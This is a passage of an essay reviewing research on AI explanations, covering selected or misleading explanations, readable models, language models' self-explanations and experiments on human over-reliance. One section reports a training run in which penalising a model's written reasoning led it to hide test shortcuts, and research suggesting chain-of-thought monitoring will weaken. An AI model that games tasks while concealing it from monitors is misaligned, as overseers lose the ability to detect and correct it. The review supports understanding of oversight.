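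The classifier that detected snow instead of wolves is an example of the opposite, since the explanations made its fault obvious. The difference may be what readers already know. Anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf, but few people know which measurements of a cell ought to matter for a cancer diagnosis. Most loan applicants are probably somewhere in between. They would notice if a bank's model relied on their star sign, but not if it gave their time in a job twice the weight it should.

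Developers can select plausible explanations without bad intentions. Goethals and colleagues cite research showing that most developers choose between conflicting explanations using arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference. A developer who prefers explanations that look right is selecting the plausible ones, and may think of this as quality control.

### When provider and recipient want different things

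Having many explanations is useful when everyone involved wants the same thing. An engineer debugging her own company's model would be glad to see it from several angles, and has no reason to fool herself. Bordt and colleagues call such settings cooperative, and contrast them with adversarial ones, in which the explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests. Their main example is a loan applicant who suspects that a bank rejected her because of discrimination. The bank can foresee that she might use its explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give her one she can't contest.

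Their argument goes roughly as follows. People want explanations so that they can decide whom to trust, contest a decision or do better next time, and false explanations don't help with any of these. Among people, explanations build trust because listeners can test them, and because someone who explains badly loses trust over time. The applicant usually can't test the bank's explanation and may never deal with the bank again. A regulator can't compare it with the correct explanation either, because there isn't one. So the bank can choose whichever acceptable explanation suits it, and an outsider will struggle to show that it chose wrongly.

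Besides choosing among correct explanations, providers can deliberately produce misleading ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani have shown this, and research on "fairwashing" (making an unfair model look fair) confirms it.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an independent examiner checking the bank's model would do better to ignore the bank's explanations. To check that they match the model at all, she must be able to submit cases to the model and see what it decides. If she can do that, she can choose her own cases and test directly whether it treats, say, men and women differently. With the source code and training data, she could run more powerful tests, but she still couldn't determine which explanation was the right one.

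This is convincing about the examiner, but Bordt and colleagues go further and call after-the-fact explanations of single decisions "either trivial or harmful" in adversarial settings, which seems too strong. A counterfactual that the bank picked for its own convenience can still be true of the model. If the bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, and she later earns that much, she can test this by applying again, as long as the bank still uses the same model.

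The interests of the bank and the applicant are also only partly opposed. A bank loses money when it turns away people who would have repaid, and it presumably wants a refused applicant to come back once she qualifies. That gives it a reason to tell her honestly what to change, but not to volunteer evidence of discrimination. Its letter to her might therefore be reasonably reliable as advice on getting a loan but nearly worthless as evidence that the bank treated her fairly.

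Applicants can also compare what the bank told them, which Bordt and colleagues mention as a limited form of outside testing. In the worked example, suppose ten applicants each receive the best of five explanations, and all ten are sensible. If the cases were independent, an unsound model would produce this result only 16% of the time, and the probability that the model is sound would rise from 0.7 to 0.94. The actual rise would be smaller, because a model that can produce a plausible explanation for one unfair refusal can probably do so for the next.

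### Readable models

If the bank used a model that people can read directly, as Rudin proposes, it would have little choice in how to explain its decisions, because the model itself would be the explanation. If the bank's rules counted postcodes against people, anyone reading the model could see that.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) support this part of Rudin's case in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by several dozen researchers. They describe explanations from readable models as faithful to what the models compute, and after-the-fact explanations of black boxes as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

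The diabetes example shows that quite different models can make nearly the same predictions, so a bank with several accurate, readable models to choose from might pick the one that looks best in public. Choosing a model this way is less worrying than choosing among explanations, because the bank has to decide loans by the rules it publishes. An applicant who reads that two missed payments lead to a refusal has learned how the bank will treat her.

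People can misread readable models, however. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, accept that accurate readable models may be feasible, but argue that a complete explanation of one would usually be too much for a person to understand. Any version short enough to follow leaves something out. This objection hardly applies to the three-rule model of rearrest, which fits in a sentence, but it does apply to a scoring system with dozens of entries, because somebody has to summarise it for applicants and can choose what to include.

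A reader can also understand every rule and still draw the wrong conclusion. Bordt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic algorithm trained on data such as age and blood pressure. An explanation might give age as the reason for a diagnosis when the real cause of the illness is smoking, which nobody recorded. The same could happen with a readable model, because a patient could read rules that correctly state how it used age and still wrongly conclude that her age had made her ill.

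There is also little direct evidence on how readable models fare when the provider has something to hide. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research on the question. In 2023, Goethals and colleagues saw no manipulation problems with such models and recommended further study.

People who recommend readable models can also have commercial interests. In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) urge policymakers to distinguish between models that are readable from the start and black boxes that are explained afterwards, especially in high-risk settings. The distinction is sensible, and Rudin drew it earlier. But all three hold senior posts at PolyML, a company with its own technique for building explainable models, so they stand to gain if regulators take their advice.

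### Reasons written by language models

A language model will generate reasons for almost anything it has written, and they usually sound sensible. They are therefore weak evidence of how it produced an answer, unless they vary with what caused the answer.

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that this text isn't an explanation, because the model can't access the internal calculations or training data behind its first answer and so can't report on them. Sarkar calls the text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. Asking for the answer and the reasons together may make the two more coherent, but doesn't solve this problem.

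Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in legal databases. Since ChatGPT could give this reply about invented cases as well as real ones, the reply was not evidence that the cases existed.

Sarkar thinks such texts can still be useful. A system could disclose that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer to help the user think. Users often don't need to know how the model works internally. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, mostly wants to know what the formula does, and can check an explanation of that against the formula itself.

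A model's stated reasons aren't a direct report of its calculations, but they could still carry information about its behaviour, much as people's explanations of their own conduct are useful even though they know little about their neurons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by having other AI models predict how a language model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong.

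This is a good defence of imperfect reasons, because the explanations gave the AI predictors new information about the models. But even in the best cases, about two-thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong. Predicting a model's behaviour is also different from knowing whether that behaviour is good, and a person reading one explanation might do worse than the AI predictors.

It is unclear whether larger models give more faithful reasons. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models' counterfactual explanations of their own answers, counting one as faithful if the suggested edit changed the answer. Each doubling of model size went with a 12-point increase in faithfulness. The larger models' explanations also overlapped more with the reasons people gave, so plausibility improved along with faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used a different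 test and found that weak models explained themselves poorly, but that size made no consistent difference beyond a modest level of ability. Earlier, in 2025, Siegel and colleagues had found that faithfulness improved with size, while Matton and colleagues had found the opposite.

Some of this disagreement may come from the tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. The tests rely on an assumption, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a single language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and give different reasons. Researchers would therefore need to look at many runs before calling its reasons faithful. This variation also lets a provider choose among explanations.

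Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to catch misbehaviour, such as when a model finds a way to pass the tests for a programming task without solving the problem. Because this reasoning can influence the answer, one might expect it to be more faithful than reasons a model gives afterwards.

But training can change that. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts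 in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the training, so the model was apparently also taking more of them. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. These were small runs and not part of any released model, but the comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

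Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much information was lost. Suppose a model works honestly on 70% of its tasks throughout the run and never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If it left shortcuts unmentioned as often as it did at the start of the run, reasoning that mentions no shortcut would raise the probability of honest work from 0.7 to 0.95. At the rate from the end of the run, the same reasoning would raise the probability only to 0.87. The reasoning would still be worth reading, but someone who trusted it as much as before would miss over three times as many shortcuts.

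Written reasoning may become less informative even without such accidents. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models perform when they don't write out their reasoning, and how far they can control what they write. They call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers already see OpenAI's Astra doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

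Customers mostly read the finished answer and the reasons given with it. Companies commonly use people's ratings to train their models to write both. If raters can't tell which reasons are faithful, they will reward the convincing ones. The effect is similar to showing the best of five explanations, but the selection happens during training, and nobody at the company has to decide to mislead anyone.

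## What experiments show about explanations and reliance

An explanation can affect people without containing any information. In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had an experimenter approach 120 people at a university photocopier and ask to use it first. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one (the experimenter was in a rush), and some heard an empty one (the experimenter had to make copies). When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one. With twenty pages, 24% agreed without a reason, 42% with the real reason and 24% with the empty one. So people noticed that the reason was empty when the favour was bigger.

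Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with AI in 2019. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended meals, with real explanations, no explanations, or "placebic" ones that conveyed nothing. People who got placebic explanations reported about as much trust as people who got real ones. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about asking people how much they trust a system, because an empty explanation may score as well as a good one.

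### What people say about their trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. This means that about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with explainability (0.2 squared). They call the correlation moderate in their summary and weak in their results, and it is weak by the scale they use.

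The studies' results also differ. Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of this variation to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in another similar study could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.38, so explanations may have almost nothing to do with trust in some settings.

Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", but a correlation can't establish that. People who already trust a system may think better of its explanations. The correlation also can't show whether the trust was warranted, since extra trust in a bad system counts just as much as extra trust in a good one. In one project they describe, residents of a Vienna district helped to design an app that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations did little for their trust, which came mostly from believing that researchers,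 not a company seeking profit, had made the app.

People's stated trust in an AI is also a rough guide to how much they rely on it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants checked factual claims with an AI's help. Those who said they trusted the AI more tended to follow it more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so stated trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed it.

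Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 2026) tested whether telling people about a model's limits would bring their trust closer to its real performance. They showed each of 418 people in the UK fifteen images of skin lesions. Every image came with the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for that prediction, and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. Beforehand, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the lesion was the same.

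This warning affected how people rated individual predictions, compared with the ratings of a group that got the least information, but only in about half of the comparisons with different measures of the AI's performance. It had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. Examples of confident or unconfident predictions also made little difference. Trust ratings didn't become more accurate with experience, which isn't surprising, since participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

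Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. The three ratings were strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Participants seem to have reported one general impression three times, rather than separating trust from trustworthiness as philosophers can. They didn't have to act on any prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning would have led them to reject a bad one.

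### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Experiments that measure decisions are more informative, but easy to misread. By 2020 several researchers had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, which is close to guessing. With an AI that explained itself they got 74.6%, but the AI alone got 87.0%. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier results, and people and AI together did not beat the AI alone in any of them. So people could have raised their scores just by agreeing with the AI more often.

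To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave reasons for an answer to the logic question.

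People and AI together now did better than either alone. But explanations did not significantly improve people's performance beyond what they achieved with the confidence score. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. People accepted more of the AI's advice without getting better at telling whether it was right. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance.

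A pilot study with beer reviews suggests that one cause of over-reliance is highlighting only the evidence for the AI's answer. Over-reliance was weaker when the AI also highlighted words that counted against its answer. If it highlighted only a favourable opening sentence, readers could easily stop there and miss a negative ending. Bansal and colleagues then tried a version that explained the alternative answer only when the AI was unsure. This may have shifted people's agreement slightly in the right direction, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

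These explanations came from outside the model or simplified it, so a model people can read directly might do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested this with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York flats with help from models that all made the same predictions. The models used either two or eight facts about a flat, and participants saw either how the model combined them or only its prediction.

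People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. These results don't undermine Rudin's point that a readable model faithfully shows how it works, but a faithful explanation doesn't help people catch errors if it distracts them from a flat that the model got badly wrong.

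### Making people think first

Explanations can make people less careful. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspect that people rarely evaluate each explanation, because that takes effort. They think people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and that this impression is more favourable when the AI explains itself.

One experiment tested ways of making people think harder, using 199 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something that had fewer but tasted similar. One group worked alone. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one of these also saw a message when the AI was unsure. The other three groups got the same kind of explanation, but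 one had to click a button to request it, one had to make their own choice first, and one had to wait 30 seconds.

Over-reliance was significantly lower in the three groups with an obstacle than in the two without one. Since the explanations were the same, the difference must have come from how people used them. People in the obstacle groups still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have chosen better alone. People who think harder may also turn down more good advice, so lower over-reliance doesn't by itself prove that they got better at telling good advice from bad.

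Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which they found harder to use, liked less and trusted less. A company that chose its design from a satisfaction survey would therefore have chosen one that led users to accept more of the AI's mistakes. The designs that reduced over-reliance also gave the most benefit to people who enjoy mental effort, who probably needed the least help.

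### Fluent explanations from language models

The explanations in these experiments were mostly highlights, formulas or short lists of features. Language models write theirs in paragraphs, which can be any length. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of length on 301 people, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment. Longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch thinks people take length and fluency as signs of expertise. This is sensible with humans, who usually have to know a subject to discuss it at length, but not with language models.

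In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students puzzles in which a panel was missing from a grid of shapes. The students first answered alone. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI.

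The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation therefore made them slightly more confident without improving their accuracy. However, a study of 27 people could miss a modest benefit, and the students saw the explanation only after deciding what to do about the AI's answer, so it had less chance to influence them.

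A follow-up with 100 students avoided this last problem by giving each group one kind of help from the start. Students who saw written explanations rejected the AI's wrong answers and found the right ones 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, so the result is suggestive at most.

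A more direct test is to give people wrong answers with good explanations. Valdemar Danry and colleagues reported in 2025 that an AI's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about news headlines more than honest ones did. Deceptive explanations also misled people more than an AI that labelled a headline wrongly without explaining why, so the explanations themselves contributed to the effect. Deceptive explanations were less effective when the reasons didn't logically support the conclusion, which suggests that people were reading them with some care.

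In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model write explanations for right and wrong answers to exam questions in subjects from medicine to law. Each of their 205 participants saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and rated their trust in each on a seven-point scale. Average trust was about the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59).

But these averages cover only the roughly 65% of cases in which participants said they had relied on the explanation. They gave this reason after seeing the answer, so the averages leave out cases where someone spotted a mistake from their own knowledge. When people said they had relied on what they already knew, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all the ratings, wrong answers scored about 0.4 points lower than right ones.

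On easy questions, people trusted right answers much more than wrong ones (4.98 to 3.69). More worryingly, on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and biology (5.10 to 4.76) and in business (5.07 to 4.56), subjects in which people often need an expert's help. The most persuasive explanations tended to cite sources or statistics in a neutral tone, while flattery and sympathy generally worked less well.

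Fan and colleagues had no group that saw answers without explanations, so they can't say how much of the trust came from the explanations. They also had another model rate the explanations in advance and dropped the ones that seemed least trustworthy. This makes the experiment a fair test of what a determined manipulator could do, but a poor estimate of how convincing a language model's ordinary mistakes are. Because they recorded only ratings, they also can't say how many wrong answers people would have acted on.

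### Explanations that people can check

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people often over-rely on AI because checking its advice takes more effort than it seems worth. If so, explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. The team tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI.

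People followed fewer wrong answers from the AI when a maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. Following a line drawn through a maze is far quicker than solving the maze. Explanations helped much less when the maze was easy or the explanation was itself hard to work through. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, which supports the idea that they were weighing effort against reward.

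Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit in a third study, with 80 students and LSAT questions. They chose ten questions, of which ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong. One group saw only its answers, and the other groups also saw its written explanations, explanations by human experts, or its probability for each option.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
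|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Anyone who accepted every one of the AI's answers would have scored 60%. Only the group that saw the AI's explanations beat that, by accepting more of the right answers and correcting more of the wrong ones. Simply accepting more answers couldn't have produced both improvements. The group still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

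This is the best result for explanations in the recent experiments. It is surprising because Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit with questions from the same test, and Cohen and colleagues reused the Bansal team's expert explanations. The new explanations came from a much better model and the participants were university students, either of which may account for the difference. But each group had only 20 people, all working on the same ten questions, so obvious slips in the model's explanations of two or three of its mistakes could have produced a good part of the effect. The paper also prints identical test statistics for corrected answers and overall accuracy, probably because of a copying mistake, so the statistical support for the better error correction is less certain than it looks.

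Written explanations helped with LSAT questions but not with the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because a reader can compare a verbal argument directly with the text of a logic question, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. This fits with what Vasconcelos and colleagues found about the effort of checking. However, the studies also used different models, and the quality of the explanations may have differed.

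Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people with more reason to care about being right. They organised trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. In one part of the game, players first agreed on their own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided what to submit.

The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers, which nobody could do in practice, would have given 77.6%. When a team started with the right answer, it switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. Failing to adopt a correct AI answer was more common, at 3.9%. Both mistakes became much more frequent when AI teammates agreed with each other, or with the players, on a wrong answer.

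Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12% more appropriate switching. In one case, a team abandoned its own answer, which one AI had backed with 95% confidence, because it preferred the other AI's citation of the question's text. The switch was correct. In such disagreements, picking the more confident side was barely better than chance.

Gor and colleagues observed these choices without assigning explanations at random, so they don't claim that citing clues caused players to switch better. An AI may, for example, cite clues more often when the question is easier. When players revised an answer, they gave an AI's explanation as their reason in only 4.4% of cases, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AIs. Signs of coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question best predicted a correct answer, but players relied more on quotations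 and on words that matched the question. Of the strongest predictors, only the use of evidence from the question was linked to both correct answers and persuading players.

If the benefit comes from checkable evidence, people may need that evidence more than the explanation. Warren and colleagues gave all participants two documents they could open beside each claim. One group also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

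Participants followed 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. The gap between these rates was 37 to 39 points in all three groups, so the explanations didn't cause over-reliance, but they didn't improve participants' judgement either. Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier experiments where the sources were links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them.

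People who got explanations opened just over half of the available documents, compared with about 83% for people who got none. Opening fewer documents did not harm them in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations summarised the documents reasonably well and people looked more closely when something seemed off. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. If explanations were written to mislead, checking less could harm the people who relied on them.

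Because every participant had documents, Warren and colleagues can't show how much the documents helped. Participants could also easily reject the AI's verdict by choosing to "do more research", without having to find the right answer themselves.

Most of these results fit a pattern. Explanations help people judge advice when they point to something people can check for themselves, such as a path through a maze, a clue in a question or a step in an argument. When readers can't check an explanation, or can't be bothered to, they mostly take it as a sign that the AI is competent. Koch describes a related finding by Moritz von Zahn and colleagues that explanations can help people better judge when to hand a decision to an AI, if they show how the AI's reasoning differs from their own.

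There are exceptions. The people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment could have checked the highlighted words against the rest of a short beer review, but they still over-relied on the AI. Fan and colleagues' participants were good at rejecting wrong answers in mathematics and law, where they could follow an argument, but just as good in politics and history, where they mostly needed facts. Prior knowledge probably explains some of this. Being able to check also isn't enough if people have no reason to make the effort, as the meal experiment showed.

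### Participants and stakes

Most participants were students or paid online workers who had little to lose from mistakes. Warren and colleagues paid a flat £4.50, while Cohen and colleagues gave their students an incentive to answer correctly by paying ten shekels for each correct answer. People in the maze experiments relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more, so experiments with small rewards may exaggerate how careless people are when something important depends on the answer.

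Other features of the method may make people look more careful than they are in ordinary life. The AI was wrong half the time in Warren and colleagues' experiment and three-quarters of the time in Fan and colleagues'. Someone who uses a system that is wrong once in fifty cases has much less practice at catching its mistakes and is much more used to agreeing with it. Sessions also usually last less than an hour, and the experimenters have arranged for participants to pay attention.

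Feedback also seems to matter. In the trivia tournaments, teams' accuracy when their AI teammates disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Teams saw how their AI teammates performed and could learn which ones to believe. Refused loan applicants rarely get that kind of feedback.

Questionnaires have a further problem, which Visser and colleagues trace to treating distrust as the absence of trust. They argue that a person can strongly trust and distrust a system at the same time. A single scale from low to high trust cannot describe a doctor who is glad to use a diagnostic program but still checks its results, though she may well be the user a hospital should want.

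The people in the AI experiments were also nearly all users of a system, deciding how to use its advice. None had just been refused a loan by the system whose explanations they were reading, and no company stood to profit if they accepted those explanations. A refused applicant has far more at stake than someone judging beer reviews, so she may read the bank's letter more carefully, but she has less information to check it against.

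## Informing, persuading and manipulating with explanations

When a bank refuses an applicant and she can't check the explanation in its letter, the bank's purpose in writing it matters a lot. The bank may have wanted to describe its model, tell her something she could follow, or just stop her from complaining.

### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two ways of producing explanations. Both use a simple model, such as a decision tree (a chart of questions leading to an answer), to imitate a complicated one. A descriptive strategy makes the simple model match the original as closely as that type of model can. A persuasive strategy makes the match less close to suit the reader's knowledge, expectations or preferences. For example, a developer might fit a tree 40 questions deep and then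 cut off everything below the tenth. Herman counts this cut as persuasive, although it needn't mislead anyone and few readers could follow 40 questions.

"Persuasive" therefore covers both a shortened decision tree and a story meant to reassure. A descriptive explanation can also be dishonest. A bank could choose the type of explanation that makes its model look best, then match the model as closely as that type allows, and the result would still be descriptive by Herman's definition. Herman asks when it is unethical to manipulate an explanation to persuade people better, but leaves the question open.

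Herman worries mainly about how researchers test explanations. People tend to trust and understand models that match their expectations. If their expectations are wrong, explanations that share the error will score well on tests that ask people for their opinion. Journals publish the methods that score best, other researchers copy them, and the field may drift towards persuasion without anyone intending it.

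*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) treats "persuasibility" as a quality to measure, and describes scoring an explanation by how well it agrees with the features that human annotators marked as important. LIME's most useful finding, that a classifier was using the word "Posting" to detect atheism, would have scored badly by that measure. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) applies Herman's distinction to the paragraphs that language models write. Researchers often regard these as persuasive, but mostly expect scores for individual features to be descriptive.

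Herman proposes two remedies. The first is to produce the descriptive version of an explanation and then alter it for the reader in a separate step, so that someone could compare the two. The second is to write the reader's expectations into the formula that generates the explanation. Herman suggests a penalty for disagreeing with the reader, multiplied by a number *C* between 0 and 1 that represents how firmly the reader trusts their own judgement.

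Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, and she expects 80%. If the developer adds Herman's penalty to the usual squared error, the simple model's estimate *e* for her should minimise (*e* − 55)² + *C*(*e* − 80)². The solution is *e* = (55 + 80*C*) / (1 + *C*). With *C* at 0, the explanation gives the model's 55%. With *C* at 1, it gives 67.5%, halfway to her expectation. That would be a poor explanation of her refusal, but anyone who read the formula could see how far the developer had moved the estimate towards what she expected.

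### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. An explanation looks like rational persuasion because it offers reasons, so philosophers need a way to tell when offering reasons becomes manipulative.

Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that this definition is very narrow. Guilt trips and peer pressure seem manipulative, but their targets still think about what to do. Few explanations would count as manipulation under it either, since people have to read them. The empty reason given at the photocopier might, because people seem to have accepted it automatically when the favour was small.

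*Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) reports a different objection, from the philosopher Gorin. A politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because she knows this will get her elected. She seems to be manipulating them, although they are reasoning well.

Gorin also distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of bypassing reason. In the narrow sense, someone's reasoning has to malfunction given the information she has. The broad sense requires only that she can't respond to the reasons that actually exist. A bank would bypass an applicant's reason only in the broad sense if she reasoned well from the one explanation it selected but missed the fact that matters most to her.

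A second account defines manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, call it "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". This fits selected explanations, because the applicant sees the letter but not the nine explanations the bank rejected. It fits guilt trips less well, because people often notice them and give in anyway. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, adds that if victims could undo manipulation just by being alert, efforts to prevent it might focus on educating them instead of disciplining the manipulators.

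On Klenk's own account, the indifference view, someone manipulates another person if he aims to influence her effectively but doesn't choose his method in order to reveal reasons to her. He needn't wish her harm, and she may benefit.

An organisation with a good motive for explaining its algorithm can still manipulate people, depending on why it chooses a particular form of explanation. Klenk imagines an organisation that decides to explain because it thinks this is the right thing to do. It manipulates people if it chooses videos because they will make it popular with users and scholars, but not if it chooses them because people learn well from them.

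Most organisations have several motives. Klenk tentatively suggests that revealing reasons needn't be the only aim or even the main one, but that this aim must be robust, meaning the organisation would have chosen the same explanation in a range of other circumstances. One could ask, for instance, whether the bank would have sent the same letter if another one had calmed people more. An applicant can't answer that, but a regulator might be able to by comparing the explanation the bank used with the others it had available.

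### Whether transparency can itself be manipulative

Klenk was responding to Hao Wang, who had argued in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) that accurate disclosure can be a means of manipulation. Wang's example is the FICO score, which over 90% of American lenders use to judge borrowers. Anyone can find out what kinds of data go into it. Klenk's reconstruction of the argument goes roughly like this:

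1. Disclosure tells borrowers what the score rewards, such as paying bills on time.
2. Borrowers want good scores, so they follow these rules, and gradually come to see them as natural and necessary.
3. They become less likely to ask whether the score is arbitrary, discriminatory or unfair.
4. Lenders profit from borrowers who have disciplined themselves in this way.
5. Exploiting people's weaknesses to steer them towards your own ends is manipulation, at least when you have much more power than they do.

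Steps 2 and 3 are psychological claims that need evidence. Disclosure could also have the opposite effect, since a borrower who learns what counts against her may decide that it shouldn't count. Step 5 adapts Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that manipulators exploit vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. But on their view the influence must also be covert, and FICO's disclosures are public.

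Ulrik Franke replied in 2022 that readers can accept Wang's facts without concluding that transparency is bad. He borrows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which an action is "in equilibrium" if you would still want to do it just as much after learning what caused you to want it. Suppose you plan to buy something on credit because you have read that extra debt won't hurt your score if you pay on time. If you then learn that lenders make their money from interest and decide to pay cash, your original plan was out of equilibrium. But if you pay your bills on time because it helps your score, and then learn that lenders would go bankrupt if nobody paid, you may be happy to carry on. Franke thinks it is rational to worry about transparency to the extent that it makes you do things you wouldn't do if you knew why you wanted to.

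This works much like Baier's test of a decent trust relationship when applied to a letter that the bank chose to soothe applicants. But Franke leaves each applicant to judge for herself, and most will never learn enough to do so.

In a 2023 rejoinder, Wang objects that Franke has turned a political question into a personal one. In Wang's view, people needn't examine every purchase, but a democracy needs citizens who can reflect when they want to. Wang adds that some accounts of 19th-century America describe slaves as joyful, and that even if some were, slavery still had to end. The comparison shows that contentment doesn't make a system just, but not that credit scoring is unjust or that being open about an unjust system makes it worse. Wang is more convincing about companies' motives. To avoid stricter rules, they can use selective transparency "as a psychological tool to soothe" the public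 and regulators, a phrase Wang takes from another researcher.

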